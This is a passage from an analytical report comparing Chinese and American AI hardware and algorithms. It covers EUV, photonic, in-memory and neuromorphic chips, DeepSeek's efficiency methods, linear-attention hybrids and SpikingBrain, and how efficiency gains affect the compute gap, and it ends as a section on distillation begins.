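TSMC's layers are about twice as dense as SMIC's, so if both companies stack two layers, Nvidia keeps its twofold advantage in density. From 2028 to 2030, only Nvidia would be stacking AI chips, and its advantage would be nearly fourfold. Even the density Huawei is targeting for its phone chips in 2031 is below that of Nvidia's Feynman. To match it, Huawei would have to stack more layers than Nvidia does, and each extra layer makes a chip harder to cool and lowers yield. Some of the tools for stacking three or more layers are under export controls.

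### China's own EUV machines

China is also trying to return to the leader's approach by building its own EUV machine. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that SMIC uses, so it can print finer lines in one pass. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Its machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focus the resulting light with mirrors that take months to make.

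Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret state project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The project's main difficulty is the optics. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a prototype to commercial chips, though China has the advantage of copying an existing machine.

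In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt EUV light source with 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources produce several hundred watts. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source takes longer to expose it. If exposure time were the only limit, a machine that processes 200 wafers an hour with a 500-watt source would process six with a 15-watt one.

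*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes to persuade Washington that export controls are futile. The people behind the secret Shenzhen project had no such reason to exaggerate, but their 2030 date is for the first working chips, and volume production would come later.

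China is further along with immersion DUV, the generation before EUV. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that a state-backed company began producing these machines in 2026, with SMIC and CXMT among the first customers. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make them on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right, since James puts Chinese output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130. The Chinese machines also do no more than the ones SMIC already has. They are mainly useful as insurance in case the Netherlands and Japan stop selling and servicing their own machines.

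### Computing with light

Photonic chips do arithmetic with light. A common component, the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The delay determines how far the two halves reinforce or cancel each other. In the simplest arrangement,

output = input × cos²(φ/2)

where φ is the delay expressed as an angle. If the brightness of the input stands for 0.8 and φ is 90 degrees, half the light gets through and the output stands for 0.4. The device has multiplied 0.8 by 0.5. A mesh of such devices multiplies a list of inputs by a whole matrix in the time light takes to cross the chip. Matrix multiplication takes more than 95% of the time and energy that large language models use, according to *LightCode* (2025).

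These chips appeal to Chinese planners because older factories can make them. The infrared light in most of them has a wavelength above 1,000 nanometres, so the channels that carry it are hundreds of nanometres wide and do not require EUV. CSIS's *Controlling Light* reports that SMIC made ACCEL, a partly optical vision chip from Tsinghua University, on a decades-old 180-nanometre process. It also quotes Chen Wenling, an economist at a state-backed think tank, who said in 2023 that photonics could let China "change lanes and overtake".

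But the long wavelength also makes the components large. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives their size as micrometres to millimetres, so a photonic chip holds far fewer of them than an electronic chip holds transistors.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University is at the centre of the Chinese effort. In June 2025 its photonics hub, CHIPX, completed a line that makes photonic chips from thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal that lets a voltage control light. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* describes it as a research line with a capacity of 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. That is about the same wafer area as SemiAnalysis forecast SMIC's advanced lines would produce in a day and a half in 2026.

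In June 2026 the university opened a laboratory for photonic computing with Lightelligence, a start-up whose shares had risen about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong that April. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called optical computing an important route to more computing power. He admitted that it faces "fundamental scientific challenges" and has no mature software, according to The Next Web's *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (2026).

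Much of the difficulty lies in converting between light and electronics. A model's weights and inputs are digital numbers in electronic memory. Converters have to turn them into voltages that control the light, then turn the detectors' readings back into numbers. Multiplying by an N × N matrix requires converting N inputs and N outputs, while the light performs N² multiplications. With N at 128, each conversion serves 64 multiplications, which is a favorable ratio.

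This advantage disappears when the weights keep changing, because the chip must then convert N² weights as well. In decode for a single user, it would use each weight once and then load the next. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, has a similar problem because its matrices depend on the input. *LightCode* estimates that a pair of converters uses 25 to 80 femtojoules per number. In one optical processor reviewed in *Integrated photonic computing* (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026), the multiplication itself uses only 17 femtojoules. In complete systems, conversion and memory traffic can use ten times as much energy as the optical arithmetic.

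Analogue light signals are also imprecise, because noise and manufacturing variation limit them to about 6 bits, or 64 distinguishable levels. In large language models, a few of the values that pass between layers are around a hundred times larger than the rest. If 64 evenly spaced levels have to cover these large values, a typical value is smaller than the gap between levels and rounds to zero. Programmers can rescale the numbers to reduce this problem, as they already do for low-precision electronic chips.

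The best optical processors are still small. Qin and colleagues describe one with four 128 × 128 arrays, built by the American company Lightmatter. The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second, about a thirtieth of an H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, and came close to the precision of electronic chips on established vision and language models. Its arrays hold 65,536 weights at a time, so to produce one token with Qwen3's 22 billion active weights, it would have to reload them from electronic memory about 336,000 times. Patel and Singh conclude that even a perfect optical multiplier would face the memory bottleneck.

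Light is much closer to practical use for moving data. Huawei's CloudMatrix already has optical links between its racks. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) says that in July 2026 researchers at Peking University connected ordinary electronic chips through an all-optical network and reported a hundredfold gain in speed. Better links would help Huawei's strategy of joining many weak chips, but they wouldn't increase its supply of chips.

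The most ambitious Chinese processor is LightGen, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*. It has more than 2 million photonic neurons and generates images entirely with light, which avoids repeated conversion between light and electronic signals. Zhang reports that it was more than 100 times as fast and as energy-efficient as leading Nvidia hardware. The comparison was mainly for images and video, so it is weak evidence of how the chip would perform on language models.

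Another team has removed one type of converter by representing numbers with light sources that switch on and off, instead of adjusting their brightness. Its "Photonic Abacus", described in Tsinghua University's *Progress in General-Purpose Linear Optical Computing* (2026), has 64 channels and recognised 88% of handwritten digits in a standard test. Small conventional networks score above 98% on the same test.

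### Computing inside memory

Analogue in-memory computing addresses the memory bottleneck by doing calculations where the weights are stored. Patel and Singh put the energy for fetching one 64-bit number from separate memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip. Resistive memory can store a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a cell. When the circuit applies a voltage to the cell, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell performs a multiplication. Currents from several cells add up on a shared wire. Because the weights stay in the cells, the chip would not need HBM to supply them.

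As with light, the main difficulty is precision. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip from Peking University that finds a rough solution to a matrix equation, then repeatedly measures the remaining error and corrects it. The chip inverted 16 × 16 matrices with 24-bit precision, and after ten rounds the relative error was about one part in ten million.

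News reports often repeated the claim that this chip is 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's. That figure is for 128 × 128 matrices, and Peking University says it depends on future improvements. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* describes tests on wireless communication problems. Those problems require inverting matrices, whereas a language model mostly multiplies by them.

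Precision may matter less than scale for running language models. Developers routinely compress weights to 4 or 8 bits for inference, far below the 24 that the Peking team achieved. But a 16 × 16 matrix contains only 256 numbers, while a leading model has hundreds of billions. Training is harder still because it changes every weight slightly after each batch, and analogue cells are difficult to adjust that finely.

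A less radical version puts ordinary digital circuits next to the memory cells. Samsung has built HBM in which these circuits read data four times as fast as an outside processor can. This approach is closer to practical use, but it favours the South Korean companies that dominate HBM and can't sell it to China.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips also keep memory and processing together, but they calculate differently. Each artificial neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. Since most neurons are inactive at any moment, the chip uses little power.

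China has one of the largest neuromorphic computers, Darwin Monkey. It has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 chips, and draws about 2,000 watts, roughly as much as three H100s. An earlier Chinese chip, Tianjic, runs both spiking and conventional neural networks.

No neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model. Patel and Singh find that the largest spiking language models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the models now in use. Engineers can convert a conventional model into a spiking one, but the converted model usually needs many time steps to approximate each original value, which slows it down. Chinese researchers have also applied the idea of spikes to software that runs on ordinary chips, as in the SpikingBrain model. Over the next few years, neuromorphic chips will probably run small models in phones and sensors, which would help a rival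 spread AI but not match the frontier.

### The Sunway TaihuLight

People who expect export controls to produce Chinese alternatives often point to the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. In 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres, because it believed their machines contributed to nuclear weapons research. One of the centres housed Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which used Intel chips and was due for an upgrade. In June 2016 China unveiled the TaihuLight, which used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard ranking test.

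The ban can't have started that project. Designing the processor, manufacturing 41,000 of them and assembling the machine would take much longer than the roughly fourteen months between the two events. The processor also came from an established line, and an earlier chip in that line had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The ban may have brought the project more money or urgency, but the timing alone doesn't show that. The episode does show that an existing domestic programme can replace a foreign chip quickly.

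Tianhe-2 is better evidence of a response. Its operators replaced Intel's accelerator chips with a Chinese design, and by 2018 the upgraded machine was almost twice as fast as the original. The upgrade took about three years and kept the machine's existing Intel main processors.

Like today's Chinese AI chips, the TaihuLight had memory that was slow relative to its arithmetic. On a second test, which depends heavily on memory, it reached only 0.3% of its theoretical speed and was slower than the older Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips. The 2015 ban was also much narrower than the present controls. It denied finished chips to a few centres but left Chinese chipmakers free to buy foreign machines and memory.

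### Software and the leader's ability to follow

A new chip is of little use until programmers can run models on it efficiently. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is comparable to the sevenfold difference in arithmetic speed between an Nvidia B300 and an Ascend 950.

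Chinese chip designers split programmers among several software systems, such as CANN from Huawei and MUSA from the GPU maker Moore Threads. According to The Next Web, DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for CANN. Huawei can improve its software by fixing the problems its customers find, and Chinese laboratories short of compute have good reason to work closely with it. Photonic and analogue chips have no such customers yet, so their software will probably mature more slowly.

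The other objection is that the United States and its allies can adopt any design that works. They are already developing close equivalents of most of these designs.

| Design | Chinese work | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips | Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon's Siyuan | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium |
| Stacked logic | LogicFolding in an Ascend chip, 2030 | Nvidia's Feynman, 2028 |
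| Optical links | Peking University's network | Lightmatter's Passage |
| Optical processors | LightGen, Lightelligence | Lightmatter's Envise |
| Analogue memory | Peking University's matrix solver | TetraMem's chips |
| Neuromorphic chips | Darwin Monkey, Tianjic | Intel's Hala Point |

American work on analogue chips is well advanced. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) describes a method for reaching any required precision and reports that the start-up TetraMem can store 11 bits in a single device.

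If American companies copied a Chinese chip design, the harm to China would depend on the design. Specialised circuits and stacking multiply what a country's factories can do, so if both sides adopt them, the compute gap stays about the same. A chip that made dense transistors and HBM unnecessary would narrow the gap even if American companies copied it, because their access to EUV machines and the best memory would give them less of an advantage. Output would then depend more on older factories, of which China has many. Photonic processors aren't such chips while they rely on electronic memory, and analogue memory would have to grow from storing hundreds of weights to storing billions.

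## Cheaper algorithms and alternatives to the transformer

Most of the unusual chips described above are years away from running a leading model. Algorithms can change faster, because a laboratory can try a new one on chips it already owns. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the neural network design behind nearly all leading language models. Accounts of Chinese work on algorithms often mix up cheaper transformers, replacements for the transformer, and routes to AGI that don't centre on language models. There is strong evidence that Chinese developers have made transformers cheaper. They have also replaced parts of the design in large models, but there is little sign so far that they have another route to AGI.

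### Mixture-of-experts models

A transformer passes each token through dozens of layers, each with two parts. Attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's weights, and in an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses all of those weights.

A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward network into many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 384 experts in each layer and uses six of them for each token, plus one expert that all tokens share. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the model's size as 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for each token.

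Training cost depends on the number of active weights, so a dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would cost about 33 times as much to train on the same text. That ratio overstates the saving, because the dense model would also perform better. DeepSeek's 2024 report on an earlier model, V2, has a fairer comparison. V2 cost 42.5% less per token to train than the company's older dense model with 67 billion weights, and V2 performed better.

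A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the input China is shortest of. The router may pick any expert, so all 1.6 trillion weights have to be ready in memory even though each token uses few of them.

### Compressed and sparse attention

For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The model compares a new token's query with the key of every earlier token to measure how relevant each one is. It converts the results into shares that add up to one, using a function called softmax, and then averages the values, weighted by those shares.

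A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, which is 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model also has to keep the keys and values for all earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the KV cache. In a common design with 61 layers, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 250 gigabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of an Nvidia B300.

DeepSeek has reduced this burden in steps. V2 stored keys and values in a compressed form, which made the cache 93% smaller than in the 67-billion-weight model. V3.2, from 2025, added sparse attention, in which each token looks at only a selection of earlier ones. V4 alternates between two methods:

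- **Compressed sparse attention** merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A cheap component called the indexer scores the entries, and the model applies attention only to the best 1,024.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and applies attention to all the entries.

With a million tokens of text, the first method has 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them in full. The second has about 7,800 entries. Both also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

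With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation and 7% as much cache. V4's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in the common design above, or roughly 5 gigabytes instead of 250. This saves the kind of memory China lacks. The tradeoff is that V4 becomes less accurate at finding details in texts longer than about 128,000 tokens.

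These percentages are for running the model on very long texts, and the savings are smaller on short ones. These savings also haven't led DeepSeek to use less compute in training. It used its better methods to build a larger model, V4-Pro. By the formula for training compute, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as V3 in 2024.

### Low-precision arithmetic and slower networks

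Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers is faster than with 16-bit ones and needs half the memory, but over trillions of tokens the rounding errors can ruin a training run. To prevent this in V3, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most multiplications but gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value would not cause the others to round to zero. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

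V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This widely quoted figure excludes salaries and all the experiments before the final run.

V4 stores the weights of its experts in 4 bits, which halves the memory they need compared with 8 bits. This doesn't make current chips run any faster, but DeepSeek calculates that future chips could be a third more efficient at this kind of arithmetic.

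DeepSeek has also reduced the need for fast connections between chips. V4's experts sit on different chips, and its software handles them in small groups. While one group is computing, the software sends the tokens for the next. This makes inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as with good software that lacks this feature. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips.

DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough to hide communication behind computation for 6.1 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950, which performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, would need about 163 gigabytes per second. Huawei advertises far more bandwidth than that for each chip, so even a congested network might be fast enough for a model like V4.

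These improvements have kept DeepSeek close behind the best American models. The company estimates from reasoning tests that V4 trails them by three to six months.

### How linear attention avoids the square

DeepSeek's methods compare queries with fewer keys. Linear attention avoids these separate comparisons by doing the multiplications in a different order.

Suppose that keys, values and queries are single numbers. Two earlier tokens have keys 2 and 3 and values 5 and 4, and the new token's query is 10. If the model leaves out softmax, it multiplies the query by each key, multiplies the result by the matching value, and adds up:

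(10 × 2) × 5 + (10 × 3) × 4 = 220

It gets the same answer by multiplying each key by its value first:

10 × (2 × 5 + 3 × 4) = 10 × 22 = 220

The model can therefore store only the total, 22, and discard the individual keys and values. Each new token adds its key times its value to the total. Ordinary attention can't use this shortcut, because softmax applies an exponential function to each query–key product before the terms are added.

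In a real model, each key and each value is a list of numbers, and the total is a grid of numbers. If each list has 128 numbers, the grid has 128 × 128 = 16,384, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Doubling the length of the text then only doubles the computation, and the memory for earlier text doesn't grow.

The grid's fixed size is also the weakness of linear attention. As the text gets longer, more information has to share the grid, and the model has trouble recovering an exact detail such as a name or a number. Newer versions let old information fade, or remove what the grid holds for a key before storing a new value under it. These versions lose less information, but the grid can still hold only a limited amount.

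Linear attention also does little for short texts. According to earlier work cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), it is faster than ordinary attention only for texts of about 8,000 tokens or more.

### SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain, from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the Chinese project that people most often describe as a break with the transformer. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng et al., 2025) presents two models. The smaller has 7 billion weights and alternates between linear attention and attention to only the most recent 4,000 tokens. The larger has 76 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for each token, and keeps ordinary attention in four of its 28 layers.

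The researchers made both models by converting an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They copied its weights into the new design, which is possible because linear attention also uses queries, keys and values. For the larger model, they also copied each feed-forward network several times to make experts. They then trained the models on about 150 billion more tokens so the copied weights could adapt to the new kind of attention. Training a model of this type from scratch usually takes around 10 trillion tokens.

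The converted models are weaker than the original on all five tests of general ability, where higher scores are better. Qwen has two columns because the researchers tested it with different software for each comparison.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Chinese knowledge (CMMLU) | 71.6 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
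| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 69.8 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

The larger model has ten times as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B and still scores slightly lower.

SpikingBrain is much faster than Qwen on extremely long texts. When the input was a million tokens long, the researchers found that the smaller SpikingBrain model produced its first output 26.5 times as fast. News reports often repeated a figure of more than 100 times for 4 million tokens, which is an extrapolation because the researchers couldn't run Qwen on an input that long. The extrapolation is reasonable. If the number of chips grows in step with the text, then text four times as long takes ordinary attention four times as long and SpikingBrain about the same time, and 4 × 26.5 is 106. But few users need 4 million tokens,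 and at 128,000 tokens the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.8 times, depending on the software.

The "spiking" in the name refers to a separate technique, which rounds the numbers that pass between layers to small whole numbers and writes each as a short series of pulses and gaps. About 69% of the positions in these series are gaps. A neuromorphic chip could skip them to save power, but an ordinary AI chip processes them all. Pan and colleagues estimate that suitable hardware would use 97.7% less energy per multiplication than 16-bit arithmetic, but they did not run the model on such hardware. The speed on long texts comes from linear attention, and the scores in the table are for versions without spikes. Adding spikes and 8-bit weights lowers the average score by another 1 to 2 percentage points.

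SpikingBrain's models were converted from a transformer, which weakens the claim that they are an independent path. Most of their capabilities come from Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had already trained. By the usual formula, the smaller model's extra training took about 7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fiftieth of what Qwen2.5-7B needed, even using the researchers' low figure of 7 trillion training tokens for Qwen. The experiment doesn't show that a spiking model could learn as much from scratch, so China would still need to train good transformers to convert.

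The hardware is better evidence of independence. SpikingBrain's training used hundreds of C550 chips from the Chinese company MetaX, and one run continued for more than two weeks without interruption. The chips achieved 23% of their rated speed, which is low but usable. DeepSeek, by contrast, had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. But SpikingBrain's run was far smaller, and training its 76-billion-weight model relied on Nvidia's Megatron software.

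The next version, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), was converted from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on Nvidia A100 chips instead of Chinese hardware. The work took fewer than 7,000 chip-hours, or about nine days on 32 chips, and produced a text model and one that also handles images. The text model recovers more than 95% of the original's average score on general tests. It also attends more closely to exact details in the text, which is one reason its speed-up at 4 million tokens is only tenfold. Conversion has thus become a way to adapt a finished transformer to long texts that takes little compute.

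### Hybrid models

Several companies now train large models from the start with a mix of linear and ordinary attention. In these hybrids, most layers usually keep a running total, and a few can still look up any earlier token exactly.

| Model | Developer | What supplements ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, China | Gated DeltaNet, in 48 of 64 layers |
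| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group, China | Lightning Attention |
| Nemotron 3 | Nvidia, United States | Mamba-2 |
| Granite 4.0 | IBM, United States | Mamba-2 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that relies heavily on linear attention, is the best evidence that the approach works at full scale. Moonshot's July report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 57.1, within three points of the leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (59.9) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (58.9).

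Moonshot says on its Kimi website that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, its model from a year earlier. Linear attention accounts for only part of that gain. K3 also has more experts, new connections between layers, and better training data, and the company hasn't published a separate figure for each. An improvement of 2.5 times in a year is also no faster than the threefold annual progress assumed in the earlier calculation of China's lag, so it is about enough for a laboratory to keep its place.

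Results for other hybrids are also hard to attribute to linear attention. Ling 2.5 produces 3.5 times as many tokens a second as Kimi K2 on inputs of 32,000 tokens, but Raschka points out in *hybrid attention* that the figure comes from the developer's own comparison of two complete systems.

Some laboratories have decided against linear attention. MiniMax used it in an earlier model, then returned to full attention because accuracy had fallen in reasoning and long conversations. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* reports that MiniMax's M2.5 model kept full attention for reliability. DeepSeek has also stayed with a transformer.

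The hybrids mostly change the proportions of the transformer's parts rather than replacing it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear attention helps determine what information the model looks for, while ordinary attention retrieves it. That would explain why developers keep a few ordinary attention layers even though they require more compute.

### Brain-inspired and embodied AI

Many Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone can lead to AGI, however cheap they become. The state also backs brain-inspired and embodied AI.

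CSET's 2025 report *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, describes the most ambitious local programme, in which Wuhan is introducing AI across its factories, commerce and public administration. The idea is that AI systems will become more capable as they learn from real activity in the city, which could eventually lead to AGI. The Institute of Automation and Peking University both have AI institutes there, and Huawei is a partner. One project is a large social simulator, which officials hope will help them govern. CSET expects the programme to serve as a model for the rest of the country.

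The programme's existence doesn't show that this route works, because a city can use AI in hundreds of places without any of the systems becoming more general. The programme also looks much like the ordinary adoption of AI that Beijing wants anyway.

Embodied AI also depends heavily on the transformer. Many of the best systems for controlling robots start with a transformer trained on text and images, then train it further on examples of movement. Better language models therefore tend to produce better robots. China's many factories could give it an advantage by supplying unusual amounts of data on physical work, but developers would still need compute to train on that data.

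Brain-inspired AI receives little money compared with the compute race. The journal Science reported in 2022 that the China Brain Project would get about 5 billion yuan over five years, or about 1 billion yuan a year, to fund brain-inspired AI as well as research on brain diseases and basic neuroscience. Alibaba's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 alone was almost 68 times that yearly amount.

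The amount for embodied AI is larger but harder to estimate. In March 2025 Beijing announced a venture fund intended to raise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI, robotics and other advanced technologies. A robot maker could spend its share on motors and assembly lines, so the total is a poor guide to how much will go to AGI research.

The compute these projects use is easier to judge, at least where they have published details. The extra training for the larger SpikingBrain model took about 1.2 × 10²² operations, around 1/800 of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Wuhan's AI computing centre opened in 2021 with 100 petaflops, about as much as 100 H100s. Even if it had grown a hundredfold since, it would have only a tenth of the compute of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

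China is therefore testing these approaches in small trials while using most of its compute for transformers and hybrids. Small trials suit a country that is behind, but some methods may only work well at a large scale, as language models did, and a programme with a few hundred chips could overlook them.

### How available chips decide which ideas win

An approach may also fail because it doesn't suit the chips that researchers have. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. She argued that an idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but they became practical only when programmers began running them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google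 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same job with a handful of graphics chips.

The transformer also benefited from suiting the available hardware. It can process all the tokens in a training text at once, as large matrix multiplications, which are what AI chips do best. Older recurrent networks processed tokens one at a time, which left much of the chip idle. Linear attention resembles those networks, but it became competitive partly because researchers found a way to process tokens in large blocks.

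Spiking networks are less suited to AI chips. In a traditional one, each neuron's state depends on the exact timing of earlier pulses, which is slow to simulate. SpikingBrain's designers removed this dependence on timing during training and replaced the pulses with whole numbers. Even so, Pan and colleagues wrote a separate 8-bit version of their second model for Nvidia's chips, because neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available.

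Export controls could lead China to different algorithms if they left it with very different chips, but so far they haven't. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX are also good mainly at multiplying matrices, so they suit the transformer too. But Chinese chips tend to have less high-speed memory and weaker processors, which makes changes like DeepSeek's, such as a smaller cache and tolerance for slow links, more useful.

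A bigger move away from the transformer, to models that run on neuromorphic chips, is difficult because companies have little reason to mass-produce the chips until a leading model needs them, and laboratories have little reason to build such a model until they can get the chips. A government could pay for both the chips and the model at once. China's industrial policy is better suited to this than America's, but China has committed far too little money to brain-inspired AI.

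### Whether efficiency closes the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a general model in which better algorithms have two effects. Through the "access effect", a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Through the "performance effect", a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the developer with the largest budget. A large investor therefore reaches each new capability first, even as older capabilities spread.

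As an example of the access effect, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper chips. But by 2021 the leaders were working on much harder problems.

How an improvement affects the race between the United States and China depends on who gets to use it. Suppose the leader has six times as much compute as the laggard, roughly the ratio of the rest of the world's stock to the compute available to China, including rented chips. The laggard then discovers a method that makes its compute four times as effective. The table shows the outcome in units of the laggard's original compute, with the lag calculated as before.

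| Who uses the method | Leader's effective compute | Laggard's effective compute | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 1 | 6 to 1 | 10 months |
| Only the laggard | 6 | 4 | 1.5 to 1 | 2 months |
| Both, but the leader gets half the gain | 12 | 4 | 3 to 1 | 6 months |
| Both, with the full gain | 24 | 4 | 6 to 1 | 10 months |

An improvement that the laggard kept secret would nearly close the gap with the leader. Once the leader fully adopted it too, the gap would be as large as before, though both would reach any fixed level of performance about eight months sooner than they otherwise would have.

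Chinese laboratories mostly don't keep their methods secret. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see how its layers fit together, and DeepSeek also publishes detailed papers and code. Its software for running communication between chips at the same time as computation is available in a version for Nvidia's CUDA platform. Nvidia describes V4's savings in computation and memory to its customers on its developer blog.

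Other improvements have passed between American and Chinese developers more than once. Researchers at Nvidia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models. Moonshot adapted it into Kimi Delta Attention, which it published. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), a paper from Nvidia researchers, tests Moonshot's version in a model with 31.6 billion weights and a design similar to Nemotron 3's. In November 2026 the American start-up Nous Research released its own version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists as a hybrid.

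American laboratories share less about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described its methods in detail for GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If an American company has a secret method that doubles its effective compute, a sixfold gap in chips becomes a twelvefold gap in effective compute. Outsiders can't measure the size of these secret gains, but the leading American companies probably have more of them than Chinese companies do, since they also have more compute for experiments.

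The simple table leaves out one case that favours China. Even a published improvement can help the laggard more than the leader if it saves a resource that only the laggard is short of. Suppose China has enough processors for 3 units of work but only enough memory for 1, while the United States has enough processors for 6 and enough memory for 10. China can do 1 unit and the United States 6. If both adopt a method that cuts memory use to a third, China can do 3 units, but the United States can still do only 6 because its processors limit it. The American lead falls from sixfold to twofold.

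V4's small cache might work a little like this, though the effect would probably be smaller than in the example, because memory also limits American companies when they serve many users with long texts. American companies could also adjust over time by buying chips with more processing power per gigabyte of memory. Still, methods that suit Chinese hardware are the most likely to keep some of their value to China after publication.

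Efficiency helps a country more if it mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. Pilz and colleagues point out that many tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. A program that sorts parts on an assembly line or answers routine customer questions may reach that ceiling well before the frontier. The leader then gains little from its extra compute, while more efficient algorithms let the laggard catch up. DeepSeek's V4-Flash activates only 13 billion weights for each token, yet in the company's own tests it reasons about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when given enough time. A model like that may be good enough for much of the work AI Plus is meant to bring about, and China could run many more copies of it than of a larger model.

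## Training on a rival's outputs

A laggard can also save compute through distillation, which means training its own AI model on the outputs of one the leader has already trained. American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a huge scale with American models. There is good evidence that they do, but it is much less clear how much they gain from it.

### How distillation works

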